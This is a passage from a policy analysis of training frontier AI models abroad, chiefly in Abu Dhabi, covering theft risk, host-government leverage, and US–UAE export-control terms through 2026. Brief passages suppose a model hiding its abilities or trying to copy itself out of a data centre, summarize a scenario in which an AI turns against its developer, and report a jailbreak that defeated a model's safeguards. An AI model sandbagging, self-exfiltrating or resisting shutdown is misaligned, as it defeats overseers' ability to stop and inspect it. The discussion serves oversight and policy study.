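Even a completely honest local partner would not settle the worries of AI safety researchers, who study how people might lose control of very capable AI systems or use them to cause catastrophic harm. These researchers expect future models to be far more powerful than today's, so they care who gets such a model first, who has a say in its use, and whether anyone could shut it down in an emergency.

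Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the case for training frontier models in the United States to a wide audience. Few people outside AI safety circles had heard of him until June 2024, when he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page monograph, online (Fortune, 2025). In it, he predicted that AI could automate AI research and compress a decade of progress in methods into a year or less, and that the result would give a decisive military advantage (Aschenbrenner, 2024). *The AI Export Dilemma* quotes him asking whether the infrastructure for the next Manhattan Project should belong to "some capricious Middle Eastern dictatorship" (Winter-Levy, 2024).

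Aschenbrenner also answered the main argument for building abroad, the shortage of electricity, by proposing to run the largest clusters on American natural gas. Dubach, who checked his predictions in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* in May 2026, credits him with seeing early that power would be the bottleneck. OpenAI's site in Abilene now gets part of its power from natural gas.

### A lead to spend on safety

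A long lead gives a developer time to test a model for dangerous behaviour before using it. A developer that is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival can spend six months on tests and repairs and still be six months ahead. But if the rival has stolen a nearly finished checkpoint, that six-month delay could let the rival put the model to use first.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that in a close race companies would rush out models without prudent checks and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and wants policies that would extend the lead to 12–24 months.

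Anthropic also cites evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations. A US government testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic would benefit commercially from tighter limits on these competitors, but it did not produce the test result.

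*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, illustrates the danger. Chinese spies steal a frontier model from an American company, which later finds evidence that its newest system is working against it. China is only a couple of months behind, so the people in charge are tempted to continue despite this evidence. In one of the two endings they do, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. The scenario explains well how a theft could lead to a reckless decision, but it is not evidence of how likely that is.

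A lead over China does less for safety if the developer also has close rivals at home. An American company that paused for six months would lose customers to other American companies, however far behind Chinese developers were.

A company that stole a model would also need chips. Heim told ChinaTalk that a company with ten times its competitor's computing power in effect has ten times as many AI agents working for it. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States could have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its export rules. A Chinese company with a stolen model would therefore catch up for a while and then probably fall behind again, although even a few months of parity could matter a great deal if progress were fast.

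The argument is only loosely related to where a model is trained, since using a foreign site probably raises the present risk of theft only modestly. If foreign electricity let American developers train sooner, building abroad might even lengthen their lead.

### What an authoritarian host could gain

Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect countries that host frontier computing to have a substantial say over which safety tests a model must pass, what values it has and what people may use it for. They add that a host does not automatically control the models that foreign companies train there. The UAE would have to bargain for influence. It could, for example, make its approval of OpenAI's next cluster depend on how ChatGPT handles criticism of the ruling families. MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI’s “Stargate UAE” Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism* quotes a political adviser who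 expects the UAE's limits on free speech to apply to OpenAI too.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues and Anthropic also fear that AI could entrench authoritarian rule. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and skilled workers, who may refuse orders or demand rights, and AI could do much of their work. But a government can use a model this way without hosting its training. The UAE could run one on G42's own chips or rent access to one, so moving one American training run back to the United States would do little to protect Emirati dissidents. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) found internet records suggesting that staff at G42 and at MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, can already use Claude.

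The argument is stronger if the host government might take the model itself. Winter-Levy, setting out the case for strict controls, compares data centres with the Suez Canal, which Egypt seized in 1956, and suggests that a government might seize them if its officials thought a major breakthrough was imminent. A government that believed it had a decisive model on its territory would care much less about losing future shipments of American chips.

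The strength of this argument depends on how suddenly AI improves. Winter-Levy notes that supporters of strict controls often expect abrupt breakthroughs, while supporters of wide exports tend to expect AI to spread gradually over decades. Some recent evidence favours the first group. Anthropic says its model Mythos Preview helped the makers of Firefox fix more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

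Accidents are also a risk. Phillips-Robins and colleagues quote Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, who thinks authoritarian regimes are "more likely to make unsafe decisions regarding powerful AI systems". They compare the danger to Chernobyl, where secrecy and a reluctance to report bad news contributed to the disaster. OpenAI's engineers in Abu Dhabi would presumably report problems to San Francisco, so the comparison better fits a model that G42 trained itself.

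Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a middle position in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He accepts that a host government could expropriate a data centre and use the AI inside it, but he worries more about China. He advises caution about very large data centres in countries with weak legal protections, but acknowledges that building abroad could help democracies compete.

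### Taking Gulf money without building in the Gulf

In a July 2025 memo to staff that Wired obtained, Amodei had already drawn a related distinction between accepting money from the Middle East and building AI infrastructure there (Futurism, *So Much for Ethical AI*). The investments were to be "purely financial" and give the investors no leverage. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that he wrote that the region had easily $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He admitted that the investments would benefit "dictators", but thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

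The distinction is real, since a minority shareholder cannot remove a server or cut the power to a training run. But Amodei himself saw how one could lead to the other. He wrote that the prospect of money in later funding rounds would give the investors "some soft power", and he worried that the largest sums might be hard to get without agreeing to other things. He described a race to the bottom in which companies gain an advantage by getting ever closer to the region's governments.

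Anthropic has since accepted Gulf money. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reports that Qatar's sovereign wealth fund was a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round. MGX then joined a $30 billion round in February 2026 and a $65 billion round in May, two weeks after Anthropic published *2028*. The Intercept accuses Anthropic of a double standard on authoritarianism, though it concedes that MGX's stake is probably small and its influence limited.

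The accusation is a fair criticism of Anthropic, but it does not refute the argument against hosting. OpenAI is more exposed on both counts, since an Emirati state investor backs its Stargate project and it has a cluster planned in Abu Dhabi.

### Stopping or inspecting a run

Suppose that two months into a training run, engineers in San Francisco find that the model is hiding abilities from them or trying to copy itself out of the data centre. They may need to stop the run at once, and outside experts may need to examine the model. The data centre's foreign owner might refuse, perhaps because it wants the model or has billions of dollars at stake.

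Stopping the run is the easier task. A run needs electricity, chips, software and the developer's keys at the same time, so the developer, the operator and the utility can each end it alone. G42 could keep the power on, but it could not continue the run without OpenAI's code and keys. If the model had interfered with the remote controls, somebody in Abu Dhabi would have to cut the power by hand, and the developer should decide in advance who.

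A refusal would be most dangerous if the host already had an unencrypted checkpoint, because the host could keep running or training the model after the Americans had left. If the machines were in Texas, a court could order the police to seize them.

American safety laws would still apply to a developer that trained its models abroad, but they would not help much in an emergency. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. The law makes no exception for training abroad. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting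 incidents. OpenAI would therefore have the same duties in Abu Dhabi as in Texas, but an Emirati company with no business in California or New York would probably have none.

Neither law lets an official halt a training run or search a data centre. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, about the cost of running the chips for five hours in a run of Astra's size. These two laws therefore don't make a training run any easier to stop if it takes place in the United States.

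Inspection depends more on location. In the United States, investigators can get a search warrant. US export officials visit foreign companies to check that controlled goods are where they should be, but they need the host government's consent, and they learn nothing about the model by counting chips.

Experts who want to test the model may not need to visit. With the developer's permission, they could query it over a network connection or study a copy of a checkpoint.

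Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, would use chip exports to get better access. According to Winter-Levy, they want Washington to make export licences and computing deals depend on safety and security commitments. A host might have to report AI incidents, protect model weights and require new data centres to identify their customers. If the terms included inspections of training runs, US officials could have more formal access to a site in Abu Dhabi than to one in Texas, where no federal law gives them a general right to inspect a run. That access would still depend on the host keeping its word in an emergency.

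Researchers who hope for a general slowdown in AI have another reason to want few host countries, because each new one adds a government that would have to cooperate in enforcing limits on training. In a discussion of *The Adolescence of Technology* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that governments could enforce such limits by monitoring chip production and large data centres, since a training run spread over many sites needs at least as many chips as a run at one site.

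### The dangers of keeping every run at home

Concentrating frontier training in the United States would give one government great power over it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, reports that the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, during a public dispute with the company. Three months later, the Commerce Department's order took two of Anthropic's models offline. Whether or not these decisions were justified, they show that a developer can come under severe pressure from its own government too. Amodei's main concern about autonomous weapons and strategic decisions by AI, according to The Decoder, is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", and this danger also exists in democracies.

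In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect that if one country seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage its AI projects, first by hacking and in the extreme by attacking data centres. If they are right, the long lead that Anthropic wants could provoke such sabotage. They still favour tight controls on chips and weights, so their argument does not support the Gulf deals.

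These are reasons to have more than one host country, but weak reasons to choose the UAE. A second host is a useful check on the US government only if its own government is accountable, and The Intercept notes that the UAE outlaws political parties and a free press. Phillips-Robins and colleagues would work with the Gulf states without relying on them too heavily, and would spread much of the computing among democratic allies.

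### Exclusion and the race

Refusing a country American technology could also make AI less safe. A cluster of Chinese chips in Abu Dhabi, for example, would come with no American safety conditions. Winter-Levy reports that Saudi Arabia, while it faced limits on American chips, expanded its joint ventures with Chinese companies and invested $400 million in the Chinese AI start-up Zhipu. Critics of strict controls fear that excluded countries would also abandon international work on AI safety, in which the UAE and India have tentatively taken part.

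But supplying those countries could bring new competitors into the race. Winter-Levy describes the concern that a contest among three or more powers would leave each less room for testing than a contest between two. This is a reason to limit the chips that G42 can use for its own models. It is a much weaker reason to oppose a cluster that an American developer rents and operates, because such a cluster does not give the UAE a frontier developer. Anthropic itself wants the United States to export more AI technology, so that Chinese suppliers do not get established first.

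Safety researchers disagree most deeply about whether a national lead makes anyone safer. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want the United States well ahead, and Anthropic thinks this would also improve the prospects for safety talks with China. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of ignoring evidence against its view. People who want a lead should weigh the extra computing power of a site in Abu Dhabi against the added risk of theft, while those who prefer a negotiated slowdown have reason to object to a record-breaking training run in Texas as well.

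## Checking the security terms of the US–UAE partnership and Stargate UAE

American officials have answered many of the objections to Abu Dhabi by pointing to agreements with the UAE. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach would easily deal with the risk of chips reaching China (The National, 2025). A licensing official or a developer's board needs to know what such an agreement contains before relying on it, but the two governments have published very little of it.

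### What the governments and companies published in May 2025

President Trump and the UAE's president attended the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus on 15 May 2025. The campus's formal basis is a framework called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The published text, the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is fewer than 200 words long. It mentions a one-gigawatt data centre within a five-gigawatt cluster and refers to "meeting robust US security standards". The two governments also agreed to make Emirati investment in the United States easier and set up a working group within 30 days to implement and monitor the partnership. The text does not name the standards, the inspectors or the penalty for a breach.

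A longer press release from the U.S. Department of Commerce adds that the UAE will take "stringent measures to prevent diversion". The governments will also cooperate on know-your-customer checks, which establish who is renting the computers. Access is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies. This restriction is probably the most useful security term in the published documents, because it limits who can use the machines. But the release does not specify who approves providers, and an approved provider such as G42's Core42 could have customers of its own.

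The release is also inconsistent about who will run the campus. According to the main text, G42 will build it and operate it "in partnership with several US companies", but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is quoted further down as saying that American companies will operate the data centres. The operator is settled only for the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. A developer renting space in the other four gigawatts would want its contract to require American operators.

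The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) lists two more commitments. The UAE promised to "further align" its national security regulations with those of the United States, including strong protections against diversion. It also promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

The matching promise addresses the complaint that exported chips and construction jobs are a loss to the United States. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt, so matching the full campus would take about $220 billion, roughly a sixth of the $1.4 trillion that the UAE has said it will invest in the United States over ten years. The promise is affordable but vague. "Invest in" could cover a minority stake in a data centre that somebody else would have built anyway,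 and the governments have not published a timetable or a method for counting the investment. The promise also has no bearing on where a developer does its largest training run.

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, published a week later, promised the one-gigawatt cluster, with 200 megawatts running in 2026, and Emirati investment in OpenAI's American sites. The partners are G42, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and the networking company Cisco. Cisco is to supply "zero-trust" security, a design in which every user and device has to prove its identity even inside the network. This would help guard against hackers and careless employees, but would do much less against an owner with physical access to the servers.

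None of these documents forbids frontier training at the site, and none promises it.

### The half million chips

The partnership's best-known term, 500,000 Nvidia chips a year with a fifth of them for G42, comes from unnamed sources and does not appear in any of the government documents. *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report published by KSL, says only that the UAE "could be allowed" to import that many. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), an analysis for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, describes the same figure as a guaranteed quota.

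The cautious wording fits later events better than a guaranteed quota would. In 2025, the United States approved 35,000 chips for G42, about a third of the 100,000 a year that, according to Just Security, the company had sought in earlier discussions.

Patel and colleagues also recommend ways to secure the site: unannounced inspections, strict checks on anyone who rents more than a set amount of computing power, limits on how fast data can leave, and background checks on staff. These are their proposals, not the terms of the deal. They wanted the working group to settle the customer checks before the chips started running, but whether it did so is not public.

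Sacks thought verification would be simple because an inspector could go to a data centre and count the server racks. That is a reasonable way to check for smuggling, since AI servers are large and heavy. Patel and colleagues also consider physical inspections essential, because anyone with access to a chip can fake the location it reports. But a rack count would not reveal whether a Chinese company was renting the chips or a spy had copied the model weights.

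### The delay of 2025 and the November licences

After the Trump administration stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in May 2025, the UAE still could not buy chips freely because older rules required a US licence for every sale to it. Middle East Eye reported that approvals came slowly, partly because officials feared Chinese access to the chips. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department also pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges before the department authorised any sales.

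The eventual approval is harder to interpret because money was also under discussion. The licence may partly mean that officials were satisfied with the money, which makes it weaker evidence that they were satisfied with the security.

On 19 November 2025 the US Department of Commerce approved exports of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". According to the statement, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were still open when Commerce announced the approvals.

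The department did not publish the requirements, and people familiar with the approvals declined to describe them to Bloomberg (Hawkins, *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*). Later accounts give some idea of what they covered. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says that certain UAE companies had built compliance systems to meet American demands on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion under earlier authorisations. Just Security adds that export licences had limited China's ability to use Emirati data centres remotely.

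The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes Jacob Helberg, a State Department under secretary, telling a House committee that G42 had voluntarily built a platform to verify its users and "track every token on their cluster". If the platform works as described, it could reveal a Chinese customer hiding behind a local company. But because it is voluntary, G42 could switch it off, and although Helberg welcomed it, he did not say that American inspectors had tested it.

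The Middle East Institute's policy brief *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of publishing the requirements as part of a clear roadmap for exports to the Gulf. Some of them could reasonably be kept secret, since a detailed account of a site's defences would help an attacker, but that doesn't justify keeping all of them secret. BIS had published 19 clauses of conditions for data centres under the diffusion rule without revealing details such as camera locations.

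The November approval was also small compared with the planned site. At Abilene's power use per chip, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would hold nearly 100,000 chips, so the 35,000 approved chips would fill little more than a third of that capacity. Only a "first batch", of unknown size, had reached G42 by July 2026, according to Just Security. The US government could still have set new conditions on most of the chips the cluster needed.

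### The July 2026 rule step by step

BIS gave up most of that opportunity on 10 July 2026. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) cites the UAE's commitment to preventing misuse of American technology, its status as a Major Defense Partner, and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Sheikh Tahnoun and other Emirati officials approached the White House after the campaign began. They pointed to India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming a major defence partner in 2016.

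The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* changed the UAE's place in BIS's country groups, which help determine what a country can buy without a licence. BIS removed the UAE from group D:3, for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and group D:4, for countries that raise concerns about missiles. Among other things, this lifted restrictions on American support for Emirati drone programmes.

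BIS then added the UAE to Country Group A:5, whose members include the United Kingdom and Australia. Under the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) exception, exporters can send many sensitive goods to A:5 countries without a licence for each shipment if they meet conditions on certification, notice and record-keeping.

These two changes would have opened AI chip sales to almost every buyer in the UAE. BIS had required licences for advanced chips only for countries in certain D groups, and it exempted any country also in A:5. To avoid this, BIS kept a licence requirement for the UAE and attached a list of exempt buyers, called Supplement No. 8. A sale is exempt only if the list includes both the final recipient and all end users.

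| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods under STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
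| Everyone else | No | No | Not applicable |

The list sets no maximum number of chips, so the rule does not limit G42 to the reported 100,000 a year or the UAE as a whole to 500,000. BIS expected to receive only about 50 fewer licence applications a year, but a single approval could cover tens of thousands of chips, and each application had given officials a chance to set conditions.

The government's exemption does not cover Emirati state-owned corporations or government contractors. Like any other company operating in the UAE, they can ask BIS to add them to the list. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The procedure does not mention the Defense or Energy Departments.

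The American companies' right to use STA directly improves security in one way, by letting them import equipment such as thermal cameras for their data centres. Anthropic is not one of the listed companies, but it could probably still train in Abu Dhabi on chips rented from Amazon or Google, since BIS has long left cloud rentals outside its rules.

The July notice may no longer be a reliable guide for sales to buyers outside the list. BIS based the requirement for the most powerful chips on a worldwide requirement from the diffusion rule, which it deleted in November. An exporter should check the current regulations before shipping to an unlisted company.

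### The older list of training countries

The diffusion rule had let validated end users train frontier models without special permission only in the United States and the 18 listed allies. The July rule put the UAE in the same export-control group as the United Kingdom, so it could look like permission to train frontier models in the UAE.

The July amendments did not add the UAE to the diffusion rule's list of allies. They cover the country groups, the STA exception and the chip licences, and do not mention that list. A validated end user would still formally have needed BIS's permission to train a frontier model in Abu Dhabi, but BIS was not enforcing that clause and deleted it in November.

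The July rule ended the chip licence requirement for G42, OpenAI and Oracle, so officials can no longer use those licences to limit frontier training. Unless an unpublished agreement contains such a limit, officials' main remaining option is to send an "is informed" letter like the one Commerce sent to Anthropic in June.

### Becoming American by 6 April 2027

G42 and Core42 are exempt for 270 days. BIS says in the rule's introduction that the two companies will have to apply to stay on the list if they do not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The binding text is stricter. It ends the exemption on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and does not mention whether the companies have become U.S. companies.

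Morgan Lewis points out that BIS did not define "US company". The term could mean a company registered in Delaware, one headquartered in Texas, or one with mostly American shareholders. The Jerusalem Post, again citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Emirati officials have in mind a company with mostly American shareholders.

American ownership would help with some of the objections. Just Security expects it to give the US government more oversight of G42's operations, and American shareholders would have their own reasons to avoid a smuggling scandal. But holding a majority of the shares might not give Americans control. If ten American funds held 51% between them and Sheikh Tahnoun's companies held the other 49%, he would probably still run G42. The buildings would also stay in Abu Dhabi, subject to the same police and dependent on the same power company.

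The deadline gives Washington some leverage until April, when G42 needs a favourable decision. It also gives G42 a reason to import as many chips as it can before then, since the exemption's expiry would stop only new deliveries.

### The dispute over the rule

Just Security argues that the July rule lets G42 buy millions of chips and host frontier models "without the security conditions the Commerce Department had imposed on earlier shipments". The rule also removed the limits on China's remote use of Emirati data centres, because those limits were part of licences that G42 no longer needs. The article adds that the United States now has less legal authority to protect model weights in the Gulf, and that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return.

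Combs reports that Core42's Talal Al Kaissi has called commentary on the rule "inaccurate". The rule's text supports him on some points. Most Emirati companies still need a licence, and G42's exemption is temporary. Approved companies must still obey BIS's controls on particular uses and users, such as those meant to keep American technology out of weapons programmes. Morgan Lewis concludes that the rule "does not generally ease exports of advanced computing items to the UAE".

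That conclusion is accurate about the number of companies but gives little idea of the number of chips. The exempt companies include the builder of the campus, both operators of Stargate UAE and the largest American cloud providers. Most of the buyers who still need licences would never have ordered 100,000 chips.

Just Security was right about remote access in July, but BIS has since filled part of the gap. The July rule requires BIS to approve all end users, and a company that only rents time on a chip probably does not count as one. The separate rule of November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Approved companies probably still have to obey this rule, because it depends on how the data centre is used. It may improve on the old licence conditions in one respect, since anyone can read it, but it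 does not cover smaller Chinese customers.

The loss of conditions on model weights has no such remedy. BIS deleted its general control on weights in the same November rule, so OpenAI and Oracle would decide how well to protect the weights in Abu Dhabi. They have strong commercial reasons to protect them well, but the government has lost a way to require this or check it.

On the day the rule took effect, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testify before the Senate Banking Committee (Senate Banking Committee, *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips*, 2026). She linked the rule to Sheikh Tahnoun's stake in World Liberty, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

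Warren makes a stronger security argument in her letter to Lutnick of 5 August (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Governments coordinate export controls through four international groups, which cover nuclear technology, missiles, chemical and biological materials, and conventional arms and related technology. The UAE belongs to none of them and has not sought to join, which Warren says is true of no other country in A:5. The UAE had promised to align its regulations with Washington's, and joining the groups would have been an obvious way to do so, but BIS instead praised the UAE's own trade controls. Warren also cites a Politico report that career officials at Commerce warned that the technology could reach China and were overruled.

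Two weeks later, two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, wrote to Lutnick to ask what changes in the UAE's conduct had persuaded the department that the risk was gone (Office of Representative Kamlager-Dove, 2026). They also asked for the text of any agreement with the UAE on export controls or diversion. Meeks is the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. If he had to ask for the text 15 months after the partnership began, a developer's board is unlikely to have seen it unless one of the governments showed it privately.

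Enforcement also depends on staffing. BIS says that it keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works closely with the local authorities. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reports that the head of BIS has described its enforcement side as understaffed. Issuing fewer licences reduces the staff's paperwork, but BIS also receives fewer reports from companies that no longer need a licence.

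### The site in December 2026

As of 5 December, less than four weeks remained to meet the promise to have 200 megawatts running in 2026. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase would open before the end of the year. EconoTimes in late October and IT Business Net in mid-November still gave 2026 as the expected date. No public report appears to have confirmed that any part of the cluster is running. Epoch AI's estimate of a December start relied on an old satellite image, so a delay into 2027 would not be surprising.

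OpenAI had not signed a lease as of September. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi in early November. They cover energy, investment and public services, so they do not show that OpenAI has committed to the cluster. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Gulf funds may join an OpenAI financing round of $20–30 billion. If they do, OpenAI would be negotiating security terms with a country from which it is also seeking investment.

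### Each objection and the term meant to meet it

The table lists the known terms as of 5 December 2026. "None known" means neither government has published a term on the subject and no press report describes one, though an unpublished agreement could contain one. The partnership deals mainly with the risk of chips reaching China, and the known terms barely address risks to a training run.

| Objection | Term meant to meet it | Is the term public? | Who enforces it | Does it still apply? |
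|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and construction leave the United States | The UAE funds American data centres as large and powerful as its own | Yes, but with no timetable or way of counting | The US government, by withholding favours | Yes; the UAE reaffirmed it in July 2026 |
| Smugglers take chips to China | Emirati promise of strong protections; conditions in the November 2025 licences | The promise is, the conditions are not | BIS and the Emirati authorities | The promise does; G42 no longer needs the licences |
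| Chinese companies rent computing time | Know-your-customer checks; the November 2026 rule | The rule is, details of the checks are not | Data centre operators and BIS | Yes, though the rule exempts small customers |
| Spies steal model weights | "Robust US security standards" | Only the phrase | OpenAI and Oracle in practice | Unclear; no known US rule sets a standard |
| The host government interferes with a run | None known | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
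| Iran attacks the site | None known; the UAE is revising the campus plan itself | Only through press reports | The UAE | The revision is under way |
| G42 has past ties to China | G42 and Core42 become US companies | The deadline is, but "US company" has no definition | BIS | Until 6 April 2027 |
| Nobody can inspect or stop a dangerous run | None known | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
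| Frontier training takes place abroad at all | The diffusion rule's training clause | Yes | Nobody; BIS never enforced it | No; BIS deleted it in November 2026 |

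## Judging sites in allied countries

Few public terms protect a training run in Abu Dhabi, so a developer that cannot get enough power in Texas might look to a close ally, such as the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Norway, France or Japan. The diffusion rule would have permitted frontier training in all six. Training in an allied country avoids some of the objections to Abu Dhabi, but not all, and has problems of its own.

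### The CNAS plan

Janet Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) argues for keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while supplying other partners with "subfrontier" computing power. Egan, a former Australian official, wrote the report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Her main reason for building abroad is electricity. She cites estimates that a leading training run could need 5 to 8 gigawatts by 2030, while data centres in Virginia wait four to seven years for a grid connection. Recent American nuclear reactors took more than ten years to build on average, compared with under nine in the UAE and under seven in China. If the delays continue, she expects American companies to start building in countries that move faster, which would erode the US lead in computing power.

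She wants the largest runs to go only to the most trusted hosts because a new model may turn out to have dangerous or military abilities that nobody predicted. She thinks other countries should still get American chips because they will otherwise accept worse Chinese technology and find it hard to remove later. Huawei still makes 30% of the world's telecoms equipment despite years of American warnings, and the British company BT expects to spend about $646 million replacing its Huawei equipment.

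For the trusted hosts, Egan would use AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Australia would provide land and energy, and Britain would mainly provide expertise, including that of its AI Security Institute. Her precedent is Pine Gap, a top-secret base in the Australian desert that the United States and Australia set up by treaty in 1966 and still staff together. Pine Gap is a good precedent for guarding a secret site on allied soil, but a commercial cluster would be harder to seal off because it would also need a gigawatt of power, regular deliveries of new chips and many contractors.

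Egan supports the Gulf deals if they come with strong physical security and cybersecurity, checks on who rents the computers, and measures against diversion. She would use the diffusion rule's security requirements as a baseline. She also suggests chips that can report their location, and joint projects in other countries, such as G42 and Microsoft's $1 billion data centre project in Kenya. In her view, the safeguards should keep the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in computing power.

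However, she sets no numerical limit for "subfrontier". Stargate UAE, which should have about twice Abilene's computing power, is hard to call subfrontier. Without a size limit or a ban on training, her plan would rely on developers choosing to do their largest runs elsewhere.

Egan admits several risks. Better methods could make computing power less important, and American tariffs could make allies less willing to cooperate. Solar power would need large batteries to supply a training run steadily. Britain has high energy costs, slow permits and local opposition. Strict conditions might push Gulf states towards China, though she thinks China has too few chips to supply them in the near term. Iran has attacked data centres in the Gulf since she wrote, and those attacks strengthen her case for remote Australian sites.

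### What an alliance changes

Theft is somewhat less likely at a site in an allied country than at other foreign sites. Britain, Australia and Canada share intelligence closely with the United States, so their security services could warn a developer about a suspicious contractor or check applicants against official records. Their governments also have less reason than most to steal an American model. But Chinese or Russian spies can bribe an electrician in Britain as well as one in the United Arab Emirates. In the earlier hypothetical example, a foreign site raised the risk of theft from 20% to 24%. An allied site with a 1% risk of its own would raise it only to 20.8%.

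Legal compulsion is a harder problem. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers, with a judge's approval, secretly order telecommunications companies to maintain the ability to give investigators access to data. Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 gives its government a similar power over technology companies. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new British users after the government reportedly demanded access. It is unclear whether either law would cover a cluster that trains models for a single developer. The developer could at least read the law beforehand and challenge an order before independent judges. Brookings plans to map how such powers differ between countries, from close allies to adversaries.

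Copyright may matter more in practice than spying laws. Training involves copying enormous amounts of text, and that copying normally falls under the law of the country where it happens. *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI companies, including Anthropic, offered Australia billions of dollars in data centres in return for a copyright exception letting them train on local work. As of July 2026, the government had not settled the question but had signalled that creators should keep control over such use, according to *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (Gilbert + Tobin, 2026). This gives developers a reason to train at home and use Australian sites only to run the finished model, whatever they think about security.

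Depending on allies is less dangerous than depending on the UAE because allies are less likely to threaten a training run to win an unrelated concession. Allied governments can still change energy prices, taxes and planning rules, and a developer that has already built there cannot easily leave. An elected government may also lose office to a party that campaigned against data centres.

The danger of military attack varies more between allies. Egan considers Australia safe from most physical threats, and Canada is probably at least as safe. Norway borders Russia, and Japan is within range of Chinese and North Korean missiles. But the United States has defence treaties with all four countries, so an attack on a data centre in any of them could lead to a much larger war, which is a greater risk than Iran took when it hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

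Choosing an ally as the host does not reduce the loss of domestic industry. A data centre in Britain takes as many chips and construction jobs away from Texas as the same one in Abu Dhabi. The Abu Dhabi site may even do less harm to American industry, if the UAE keeps its promise to match the data centres it builds at home with equivalent ones in the United States.

### Anthropic in Queensland and OpenAI in Britain

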